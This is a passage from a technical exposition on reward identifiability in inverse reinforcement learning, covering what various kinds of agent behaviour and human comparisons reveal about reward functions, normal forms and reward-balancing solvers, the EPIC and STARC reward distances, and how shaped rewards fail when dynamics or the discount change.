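### Policies that include mistakes

An observer usually sees an agent's actions rather than its Q-values, so how much the observer can infer depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·A\*(s,a)), the softmax rule. A larger β makes the agent favour actions with higher advantage more strongly. With β = 1 in the running example, the agent stays in A 31% of the time and leaves B 2.2% of the time.

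An observer who knows β can calculate every advantage from the policy. For example, the logarithm of 0.31/0.69 is −0.8, which is the advantage of staying in A. Potential shaping doesn't change advantages, so the observer can't detect it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only undetectable changes are potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If two reward functions give the same advantages, their Q-functions differ only by a function of the state. Shaping one of the rewards with that function makes the Q-functions equal, and any remaining difference between the rewards is S′-redistribution.

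In the running example, shaping hides one more number per state. Of the original eight, only two are left, the advantages −0.8 and −3.8.

The same result holds for an agent that maximizes its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, known as a maximum-entropy agent. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, weighted by 1/β. The agent's choices follow the softmax rule applied to a "soft" Q-function, whose Bellman equation replaces the maximum over next actions with

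(1/β) log Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s′,a′))

The policies differ even though the reward classes are the same. With β = 1, a maximum-entropy agent stays in A 41% of the time and leaves B 3.4% of the time. It can collect more of the entropy bonus in A, where the two actions are closer in value, and this reduces A's disadvantage relative to B.

### Optimal policies

An agent that always acts optimally reveals much less, because its actions show which advantages are zero but not how negative the others are. The corresponding change of reward is an optimality-preserving transformation. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

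Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

in every state and for every action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁.

Every state has at least one optimal action, so the maximum of the left-hand side over actions is Ψ(s). This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, and with γ below 1 its only solution is the optimal value function V\*. Ψ is therefore V\* for R₂, and the actions that reach equality are optimal under R₂. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁, its V\* satisfies the condition.

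The reward functions with the same optimal policies are exactly those whose average reward can be written as r₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Ψ(s′) − δ(s,a), where Ψ is any function of the state and the penalty δ(s,a) is zero for optimal actions and any positive number for the others. Changing Ψ amounts to potential shaping, but changing the penalties goes beyond it.

The simplest choice is Ψ = 0 and a penalty of 1, which pays 0 for each optimal action and −1 for any other. In the running example, going to B and staying there is still the only optimal policy. The other policies can change places, though, as the values from A show:

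| Policy | Value from A, original reward | Value from A, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B, then stay | 18 | 0 |
| Always stay | 10 | −10 |
| Always go | 0 | −4.7 |

Always staying is better than always going under the original reward, but worse under the new one. A policy's value is V\* minus the discounted sum of the losses from its mistakes. Under the original reward, staying in A loses 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 8, while leaving B loses 3.8 at every second step, for a discounted total of 18. Under the new reward, each mistake loses 1, and always staying makes mistakes twice as often as always going. Always staying is better only if the loss from leaving B is more than about 2.1 times the loss from staying in A, and under the original reward it is 4.75 times.

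Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can represent different objectives. The difference doesn't affect an agent that finds an optimal policy, but it can affect one that doesn't. Skalse and colleagues point out that many learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the order of all policies.

Even these results assume that the observer sees every optimal action in every state, but an agent may always choose the same one of several equally good actions. With γ = 0.5 in the running example, staying and going are equally good in A, but an observer who only sees the agent go can't tell whether staying would be worse. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also have to assume that the agent breaks ties without reference to the rewards. Otherwise, an agent could encode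 its reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it picks one of two tied actions.

An observer may also never see some states. An optimal agent that starts in B stays there, so its behaviour reveals little about the rewards in A. Staying in A might give a reward of 100 per step, so that A has a value of 1,000. Staying in B would still be optimal if the reward for leaving were below −880. The rewards in unseen states can vary almost freely, as long as the reward for entering them is low enough that staying out remains optimal.

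### The order of all policies

A reward function ranks policies by their expected return from a given distribution of starting states. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of S′-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling.

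All three changes preserve the order of policies by expected return, since S′-redistribution doesn't affect any policy's expected return and the other two shift or scale every policy's expected return equally.

No other change preserves the ranking of policies. A policy's expected return is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), where d(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The return is linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies of all policies form a convex set. Two linear functions rank the points of a convex set the same way only if, on that set, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So if two rewards rank all policies the same way, one can be scaled so that their difference gives every policy the same return. Every action must then have zero advantage under this difference, because otherwise an agent could change its return by taking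 that action more often. A reward whose advantages are all zero is a potential shaping term, up to S′-redistribution.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the order of policies, so in the running example the order depends only on the ratio between the losses from the two mistakes, 3.8/0.8 = 4.75. The optimal policy doesn't determine even this ratio, because we can infer only that both losses are positive.

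*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that every MDP, except those with one state and two actions, has pairs of reward functions with the same optimal policies but a different order of policies. In the exceptional case, at most one action is suboptimal, so there is no second mistake to compare it with. In larger MDPs, the optimal policies sometimes determine the full order, for instance when every action is optimal in every state, but the paper describes such cases as marginal.

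A wrong assumption about how the agent chooses actions can also change the inferred order of policies. Suppose an observer mistakes the maximum-entropy agent from the running example for a Boltzmann-rational one. From the action frequencies, the observer would infer that staying in A is 0.35 worse than going to B, and that leaving B is 3.35 worse than staying there. The ratio between these is 9.5, but the true ratio is 4.75. The inferred reward has the right optimal policy but orders other policies wrongly. For example, a policy that always goes from A to B, but leaves B a fifth of the time, has a true value of about 12.2 starting in A, compared with 10 for always staying. Under the inferred reward, it is worse than always staying.

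Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β and still recover the order of policies, because a wrong β only rescales the advantages. Any other error about how the agent chooses actions can lead the observer to the wrong order. If the observer only needs to recover the optimal policies, it is enough that the agent sometimes takes every action and takes optimal actions most often.

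### Comparing trajectories

Instead of watching an agent, an observer can ask a person to compare examples of behaviour. Suppose the person sees two fragments, or finite pieces of a trajectory, with returns G₁ and G₂. A common model, which developers also use to train language models on human preferences, says that the person chooses the second fragment with probability

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

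The person usually prefers the fragment with the higher return, but makes more mistakes when the returns are close.

Under this model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. Skalse and colleagues prove this by comparing a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person chooses the transition with probability p, its reward is (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]. With β = 1 in the running example, the person chooses staying in A over the empty fragment 73% of the time, and staying in B over it 88%. The formula recovers their rewards, 1 and 2, from these frequencies.

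A person who sometimes makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does. Someone who makes no mistakes always chooses the fragment with the higher return, so their choices show which return is higher but not by how much. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would not change any of their answers.

Comparing longer fragments sometimes narrows down the rewards further. Staying in B once gives 2, which is more than staying in A twice (1.9) but less than staying there three times (2.71). The reward in B must therefore be between 1.9 and 2.71 times the reward in A. Skalse and colleagues show that how much such comparisons reveal depends on the MDP. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives exactly 1 + γ, using the second action once gives the same return as using the first twice, and this tie determines the ratio of their rewards. In other MDPs, noiseless comparisons reveal only the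 order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

A ranking of outcomes may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent makes one choice and the task ends. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky action is better because its average reward is 1.5. If the reward of 3 were 1.5 instead, a noiseless person would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the risky action would average only 0.75 and the safe one would be better. A noisy person with β = 1 would prefer the best outcome to the safe one 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so their error rate would distinguish the two cases.

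The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. A person who errs 10% of the time regardless of the returns reveals no more than one who never errs. If β is unknown, the data fix the rewards only up to scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Skalse and colleagues also assume unlimited data, so the observer knows each choice probability exactly.

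Comparisons of full trajectories leave more ambiguity than comparisons of fragments. Potential shaping lowers the return of a full trajectory by Φ(s₀), so it changes no comparison if all starting states have the same potential. When people instead report the return of each trajectory as a number, shaping goes undetected only if the potential is 0 in every starting state.

Numerical returns can be used to distinguish rewards of 4 and 4 from rewards of 0 and 8, which Q-values can't. Q-values can be used to detect potential shaping that leaves returns unchanged. Neither is therefore finer than the other, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. Together, returns and Q-values determine the reward for every transition the agent could encounter, because a shaping term that averages to zero for every state and action must be zero.

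### Lotteries and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

A person who makes no mistakes can still reveal the sizes of differences in utility by choosing between lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this idea in the 1940s as a foundation for utility theory. They showed that someone whose preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with cu + d, where c is positive and d is any constant.

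Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to trajectories, with the return as the utility. In the running example, the three policies in the table above produce returns of 18, 10 and 0 from A. Someone who maximizes expected return is indifferent between a guaranteed return of 10 and a lottery that gives 18 with probability 5/9 and 0 otherwise, because 10 is 5/9 of the way from 0 to 18. The shaping potentials Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0 lower every return by 10, to 8, 0 and −10, so the probability is still 5/9.

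The free constants c and d in utility theory correspond, respectively, to positive scaling of the reward and to potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states. The reward function is less determined than the utility function, however, because even when all returns are known, the potential can still take any value in each state that is neither a starting state nor a terminal state.

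Preferences between lotteries over trajectories narrow down the reward function more than the order of policies does, because no policy can produce some of those lotteries. Suppose an action leads to two next states with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 4 for the two transitions have the same average as rewards of 0 and 8, and no policy can make either transition certain, so the order of policies is the same for both pairs. A person choosing between lotteries can be offered each transition with certainty, and would be indifferent under the first pair but not the second.

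The table lists what each object leaves undetermined. A transition is impossible if it has probability zero, and unreachable if it can't occur from any starting state.

| Object | Changes of reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Q-function of a known policy, or Q\* | S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Order of all policies | S′-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling |
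| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Returns of full trajectories | Potential shaping with potential 0 in starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and impossible transitions; in some MDPs, any change that preserves the order of rewards and which are zero |
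| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least positive scaling, potential shaping with equal potentials in starting states, and unreachable transitions; the full set is unknown |
| Preferences over lotteries of full trajectories | Positive scaling; potential shaping with equal potentials in starting states; unreachable transitions |

Everything in the table except noiseless comparisons gives enough information to act optimally from the starting states, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same.

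### From economics to general state spaces

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result for maximum-entropy policies to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved an equivalent statement in 2002 about people making a series of choices over time. If two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities under the same dynamics and discount, they differ only by a potential. Cao and colleagues gave the version for maximum-entropy agents in 2021.

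The lecture note also explains when it helps to know that the reward depends only on the state. A potential Φ can then be ruled out unless Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) is the same for every action in a given state. In the running example, staying in A leads to A and going leads to B, so this requires Φ(A) = Φ(B), and behaviour would determine a state-only reward up to an added constant. More ambiguity remains if the agent can't influence how some part of the state changes. If day and night alternate whatever the agent does, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it receives a bonus every night.

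These results assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot whose joints can be at any angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for maximum-entropy agents to very general spaces, including continuous ones. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards that depend on the state, the action and the time, two reward functions give the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by changes to rewards that the agent has probability zero of encountering. For example, changing the reward at one exact joint angle has no effect on behaviour, because a continuous variable has probability zero of taking any exact value.

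The proof resembles the one for finite spaces. The logarithm of a maximum-entropy agent's action density is β times the difference between its soft Q-value and its soft state value. If two rewards give the same densities, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the rewards differ by a potential shaping term, whose potential is the difference between the two soft value functions. Maximum-entropy agents give every action a positive density, so the same set of changes has probability zero for all of them in a given environment, and the changes an observer can't detect don't depend on the agent's reward.

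Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that one reward function in each class can be computed directly from the policy. If an agent receives a reward of (1/β) log π(a|s) for taking action a in state s, and these logarithms are bounded, then π is its maximum-entropy policy. The soft value function for this reward is zero in every state.

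## Choosing one reward to stand for a whole class

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading if they may differ by shaping. In the running example, the rewards for staying and going in A, then in B, were 1, 0, 2 and 0. Shaping with the potentials 10 and 0 turned them into 0, −10, 2 and 9. The straight-line distance between these two lists is about 13.5, although they rank all policies the same way. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two lists that are 0.04 apart but rank policies in opposite orders. To compare reward functions sensibly, we first need a rule that picks one representative from each class of rewards that differ by shaping.

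### Using the optimal values as the potential

One such rule sets Φ = V\*. Ng, Harada and Russell already considered this choice especially good, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar note, because it makes the optimal value function zero. In the running example, V\* is 18 in A and 20 in B:

| State | Action | Old reward | Shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 0.9·18 − 18 = −1.8 | −0.8 |
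| A | go | 0 | 0.9·20 − 18 = 0 | 0 |
| B | stay | 2 | 0.9·20 − 20 = −2 | 0 |
| B | go | 0 | 0.9·18 − 20 = −3.8 | −3.8 |

In every MDP, the new rewards are the optimal advantages, because r(s,a) plus the discounted average of V\* over next states is Q\*(s,a), and subtracting V\*(s) leaves A\*(s,a). Optimal actions now have reward 0 and all others have negative reward, so an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, call an MDP normal if all its optimal values are zero.

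### The geometry of the normal form

Mustafin and colleagues represent each action as a list containing its reward, followed by γP(s′|s,a) for each state s′, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the current state s. They represent a policy as the number 1 followed by its state values. The dot product of the two lists is the action's advantage under that policy. For example, staying in A is represented by (1, −0.1, 0) and the optimal policy by (1, 18, 20), so the advantage is 1 − 1.8 + 0 = −0.8.

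The entries after the reward always add up to γ − 1, so one of them is redundant. With two states, we can therefore draw each action as a point in a plane, with the entry for B on the horizontal axis and the reward as the height:

- staying in A is at (0, 1) and going from A at (0.9, 0)
- staying in B is at (−0.1, 2) and going from B at (−1, 0)

A deterministic policy uses one action from each state and corresponds to the line through those two actions' points. An action's advantage is the height of its point above or below the line. The optimal policy's line has height 1.8 − 2x at position x. The point for staying in A is 0.8 below this line, and the point for leaving B is 3.8 below it. The policy is optimal because no point lies above its line. The line also shows the values of the states, since its heights at the positions of the two "stay" actions are 1.8 and 2, which are 1 − γ times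 the values 18 and 20. With more states, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.

The paper's central tool is a transformation that raises one state's value by δ under every policy without changing any other state's value or any advantage. Let p be the probability that an action leads to that state. The transformation adds δ(1 − γp) to the action's reward if the action is taken in that state, and subtracts δγp if it is taken in another state. This is potential shaping with a potential of −δ in that state and 0 elsewhere. In the picture, the points and the lines tilt together, so the vertical gaps stay the same.

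Lowering A's value by 18 changes the four rewards to −0.8, −18, 2 and 16.2. Lowering B's value by 20 then changes them to −0.8, 0, 0 and −3.8. This is the normal form, and the optimal line is now horizontal at height 0.

### Solving an MDP by balancing its rewards

Normalizing an MDP this way requires V\*, which is usually unknown. Mustafin and colleagues propose algorithms that approach the normal form without calculating any values. The simplest, Safe Reward Balancing, works as follows:

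1. Subtract the largest reward from all rewards, so that none is positive.
2. For each state, find the smallest increase in its value that would bring one of its actions up to a reward of 0, ignoring the other states.
3. Apply all these increases together. They also lower the rewards of actions that lead to the raised states from elsewhere, so repeat step 2 until the best reward in every state is close to 0.

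If no reward is positive and every state has an action with a reward of at least −ε, then always taking the action with the highest immediate reward gives a return within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

In the running example, step 1 gives rewards of −1, −2, 0 and −2. Raising A's value by 2 brings the reward for "go" to 0, while "stay" would need an increase of 10. B already has an action with reward 0, so a single round produces the normal form. Value iteration needed 73 rounds to get within 0.01 of the original values, but most of the gain comes from step 1. On the shifted rewards, value iteration starting from zero needs only three rounds.

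Mustafin and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes in finitely many rounds if the states form levels and every action leads either back to the same state or to a lower level. In general, each round multiplies the bound on the error by at most γ, and by less if every action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. If no action can leave the state unchanged, the algorithm is equivalent to value iteration. A version for unknown dynamics needs about as many samples as Q-learning, with slightly better logarithmic factors and no learning rate to tune.

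### One normal form per class

*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies the transformations as a mathematical group. Each transformation is a list of changes in value, one per state. Applying two transformations in turn adds their lists, a list of zeros changes nothing, and reversing all the signs undoes a transformation. The orbit of a reward is the set of rewards that these transformations can turn it into.

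Every orbit contains exactly one normal MDP. Lowering every state's value by V\* produces it. There can't be a second, because the optimal values in both would be zero, so the transformation between them would have to shift every state's value by zero, which leaves the MDP unchanged. Baroncini and colleagues also show that an MDP is normal exactly when the largest reward in each state is 0.

One can therefore split any reward function into a normal reward and an optimal value function, and recover it from them. In the running example, the rewards 1, 0, 2 and 0 correspond to the normal rewards −0.8, 0, 0 and −3.8 together with the values 18 and 20. Any normal reward can be combined with any values. If β is known, a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour determines the normal reward but not the values.

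### Other representatives

For maximum-entropy agents, the log-policy reward from the previous section, (1/β) log π(a|s), is a convenient representative of the class. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount are the same as when the agent acted. In the running example with β = 1, always staying in A is worth −8.84 under this reward, and going to B and staying there is worth −0.84. The difference is 8, the same as between the original values of 10 and 18.

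Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the member of the class with the smallest average squared reward, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it in the long run. The maximum-entropy agent of the running example spends about 91% of its time staying in B, so the least-squares reward for staying there is close to zero. This choice is useful for estimation because it projects the log-policy onto a smaller space. A projection never increases distances, so the error in the reward is at most as large as the error in the estimated log-policy.

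Economists traditionally fix the reward of a reference action instead. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines sets one action's reward to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. If that average is zero, the chosen reward is the reference policy's advantage function. To compute the chosen reward, one estimates the agent's policy with an ordinary classifier and then solves a linear Bellman equation.

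The table applies these rules to the running example. The last row uses a reference policy that chooses at random.

| Representative | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | V\*(A) | V\*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Normal form | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-policy | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.03 | −3.39 | −0.84 | −0.34 |
| Least squares | −0.84 | −1.72 | 0.15 | −1.97 | −0.37 | 1.50 |
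| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −11 | 8 | 0 |
| Rewards average 0 in each state | 0.28 | −0.28 | 1.23 | −1.23 | 10.75 | 12.25 |

### A representative is a convention

All six rewards have the same optimal advantages, so a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent would behave identically under any of them. But the reward for staying in A is higher than the reward for moving to B in three rows and lower in the other three. B has the higher optimal value in four rows, A has it in one, and the two are equal in the normal form. If an observer picks a row and concludes that the agent "gets a reward for moving to B", that conclusion comes from the rule used to pick the row, not from the agent's behavior.

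One could justify a rule by assuming that real reward functions tend to be small or simple. That may be reasonable, but behaviour can't test it, since every row predicts the same behaviour. In this example, the least-squares rule would choose the wrong reward, because the original isn't the smallest in its class. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that their method selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

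The rule does add information if there are independent grounds for it. In the running example, the reward for going is 0, so an observer who knows this can take "go" as the reference action and recover the rewards 1, 0, 2 and 0 exactly. An observer who wrongly believes that the reward for staying is 0 infers 0, 8, 0 and −11, and further observation would not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests that medical researchers could fix the average reward using historical outcomes of standard care, in which case the outcome data would narrow down the reward.

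*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also warns that the method returns a reward even when the agent doesn't maximize entropy, and that this reward need not be the agent's own.

For some purposes a convention is enough. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, an agent trains against an adversary that looks for the worst reward function in a set of plausible ones. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that noisy estimates can make the adversary move among rewards that differ only by shaping. They give the example of two actions that lead to the same next state, where only the difference Δ between the rewards matters. Representing the class by either Δ and 0 or Δ/2 and −Δ/2 reduces a two-dimensional search to one dimension. They prove that replacing each reward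 with its representative doesn't change the best worst-case return if the potential is 0 at the start. In their experiments, this replacement led to higher returns and faster training.

### EPIC: distances without knowing the dynamics

Comparing reward functions is another such purpose. Engineers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this is expensive, and that a bad result may be the fault of the training and not of the reward. Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly. It first replaces each reward function R by

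C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, R(s,a,s′) falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s,A,S′), which the formula subtracts. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes constant shifts. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and it reaches 1 for opposite rewards.

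Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the return an agent loses under one reward by following the optimal policy for the other. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ · (distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward by which one judges the loss, and K is large if the chosen distribution rarely includes transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound applies to any dynamics, though K may change with them.

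"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tested EPIC in a simulated maze, comparing learned rewards with the true one over transitions from random exploration. Two methods, regression on reward labels and learning from preferences, produced rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Agents trained on them scored −5.47 and −5.57, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced rewards at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on those scored −27.3 and −30.7. The distances also predicted which rewards would work in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

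Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to defeat the method by adding a false goal in a place that random exploration rarely reaches. The reward's distance was only 0.017, but agents trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing random exploration with an expert's behaviour raised the distance to 0.397. A small distance is therefore informative only about the transitions the comparison covers.

EPIC also includes transitions that can't happen, because it draws s and S′ independently. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions, since its training data contained none of them. Their distance, DARD, draws next states from the actual dynamics.

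### STARC: distances that bound regret from both sides

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small regret relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. In the running example, suppose two reward functions both assign a reward of a million to choosing "stay" in A and ending up in B, which is impossible, and are exact opposites on every other transition. If the comparison weights all transitions equally, the shared million dominates the correlation and the distance is close to 0, even though the two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders.

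STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoid this by removing S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One replaces each reward with a representative, divides the representative by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The simplest representative is the advantage function of a fixed policy, which is also the representative that a reference policy gives. The normal form doesn't qualify, because the definition requires the representative of −R to be minus the representative of R. In a single state with two actions whose rewards are 1 and 2, the normal form is −1 and 0. Negating the rewards changes it to 0 and −1 instead of the required 1 and 0.

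With a random reference policy and straight-line distances, STARC distances range from 0 to 2. In the running example, the original reward is at distance 0 from all its shaped and scaled versions. Its distance from the reward that gives 0 for optimal actions and −1 for the others is 0.96, because the two rewards have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

A STARC distance d between two rewards R₁ and R₂ is 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way. If someone switches to a policy that is at least as good under R₂, the loss under R₁ is at most U·d times the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, where U is a constant for the environment. At least one such switch loses L·d times that gap or more, where L is another positive constant. Any other distance with both guarantees differs from a STARC distance only by bounded factors, so the choice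 of representative matters little here in theory. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and the distance depends on the environment's dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that measures size the same way. In a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, estimates of the distance from samples were much less accurate. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose distance should be 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90, probably because the estimate sums absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated one.

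## How equivalent rewards come apart when the environment changes

Rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same behaviour as long as the dynamics and the discount do not change. But people often learn a reward in one environment to use it in another. Engineers may learn a robot's reward in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world's. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from finance. To predict how a transaction tax would affect trading, one has to know what traders want, because their current behaviour is a response to a market without the tax.

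### An action that stops working

In the running example, the normal form replaced each reward with the action's advantage: −0.8 for staying in A, 0 for going to B, 0 for staying in B and −3.8 for leaving B. Suppose these four numbers are stored by state and action, then used in a new environment where "go" in A always fails and leaves the agent in A. The true reward is 1 for staying and 0 for trying to go, so an agent in A should stay, which has a value of 10. But trying to go is better under the stored reward, so an agent that optimizes it keeps trying to go and gets a true value of 0.

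The stored reward of 0 for going includes a shaping term of 0.9·20 − 18 = 0, which credits the agent for arriving in B. The agent still gets this credit when going no longer takes it there. The engineer can avoid the problem by storing a shaped reward for each combination of state, action and next state. A failed "go" then has a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9·18 − 18 = −1.8, which is worse than the −0.8 for staying.

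| Reward | Staying in A | Failed "go" | Value of always staying | Value of always trying to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shaped, stored by state and action | −0.8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Shaped, stored by state, action and next state | −0.8 | −1.8 | −8 | −18 |

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem. A shaped reward stored by state and action contains the average potential of the next state under the old dynamics P. Under new dynamics P′, the stored reward is off by

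γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,a)] Φ(s′)

For the failed "go", this is 0.9·(20 − 18) = 1.8. The error is zero for every change of dynamics only if the potential is constant.

An error in the reward doesn't always change the best action. If "go" in A succeeds with probability p, trying until it works has a true value of 18p/(0.1 + 0.9p). Staying has a value of 10, so going is better when p is above 1/9. Under the stored reward, going is best at every p. The engineer would therefore see no problem unless the action failed more than eight times in nine.

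The six rewards compared in the previous section also no longer give the same optimal behavior when "go" fails. Both actions in A then lead back to A, so an optimal agent takes the one with the higher immediate reward. It stays under the original reward, the least-squares reward and the reward that averages to zero in each state, and tries to go under the other three.

### When the reward can depend on the next state

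Storing rewards by next state helps only if the engineer knows the reward for every transition possible in the new environment. A failed "go" was impossible in the original environment, so the agent's experience there could not reveal the reward for one. The engineer could compute −1.8 only because they knew both the true reward and the potential.

The same problem can arise when every transition was already possible during training. Suppose "go" in A succeeds 90% of the time in training, and the observer knows that the action's average reward is 0. The rewards might be 0 for both outcomes, or −25 for success and 225 for failure. If the action succeeds only half the time in the new environment, its average reward is still 0 in the first case but 100 in the second.

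S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average in the original environment. If an observer knows a reward only up to S′-redistribution, its averages in a new environment are unknown for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any choice of these averages, some reward that fits the observer's data produces them.

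In the proof, the rewards for the possible next states are unknowns. The old probabilities give one linear equation for them, and the new probabilities give another. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each sums to 1, so the two equations always have a common solution.

The theorem applies to Q-functions and anything computed from them, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies. It holds for even a slight change in the dynamics, so a nearly accurate simulator does not guarantee that a reward learned in it will suit the real environment. A learning algorithm may still pick a sensible reward, but only because its inductive bias favors that reward over the others that fit.

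This result requires that the reward can depend on the next state. Otherwise there is nothing to redistribute, although a policy still doesn't determine the shaping, as in the failed-action example. One can always rewrite a reward that depends on the next state as one that doesn't by adding auxiliary states to the MDP. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that the observer may have no data about those states, in which case leaving out the next state is a substantive assumption about the reward.

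### A different discount

Changing the discount also breaks shaping, even when the reward is stored by next state. If a designer shapes a reward for discount γ and the agent uses γ′, the shaping term splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping for the new discount. The rest is an extra reward for arriving in states with high potential, or a penalty if γ′ is larger than γ.

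In the running example with a discount of 0.4, the agent should stay in A, because staying has a true value of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and going to B has a value of 0.4·2/0.6 ≈ 1.33. But with potentials of 18 for A and 20 for B and an original discount of 0.9, the leftover term adds 9 for each arrival in A and 10 for each arrival in B, which makes going to B better. The normal form makes going to B optimal at every discount, because it gives a reward of 0 to the actions that were optimal at 0.9 and a negative reward to all others.

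### Rewards that depend only on the state

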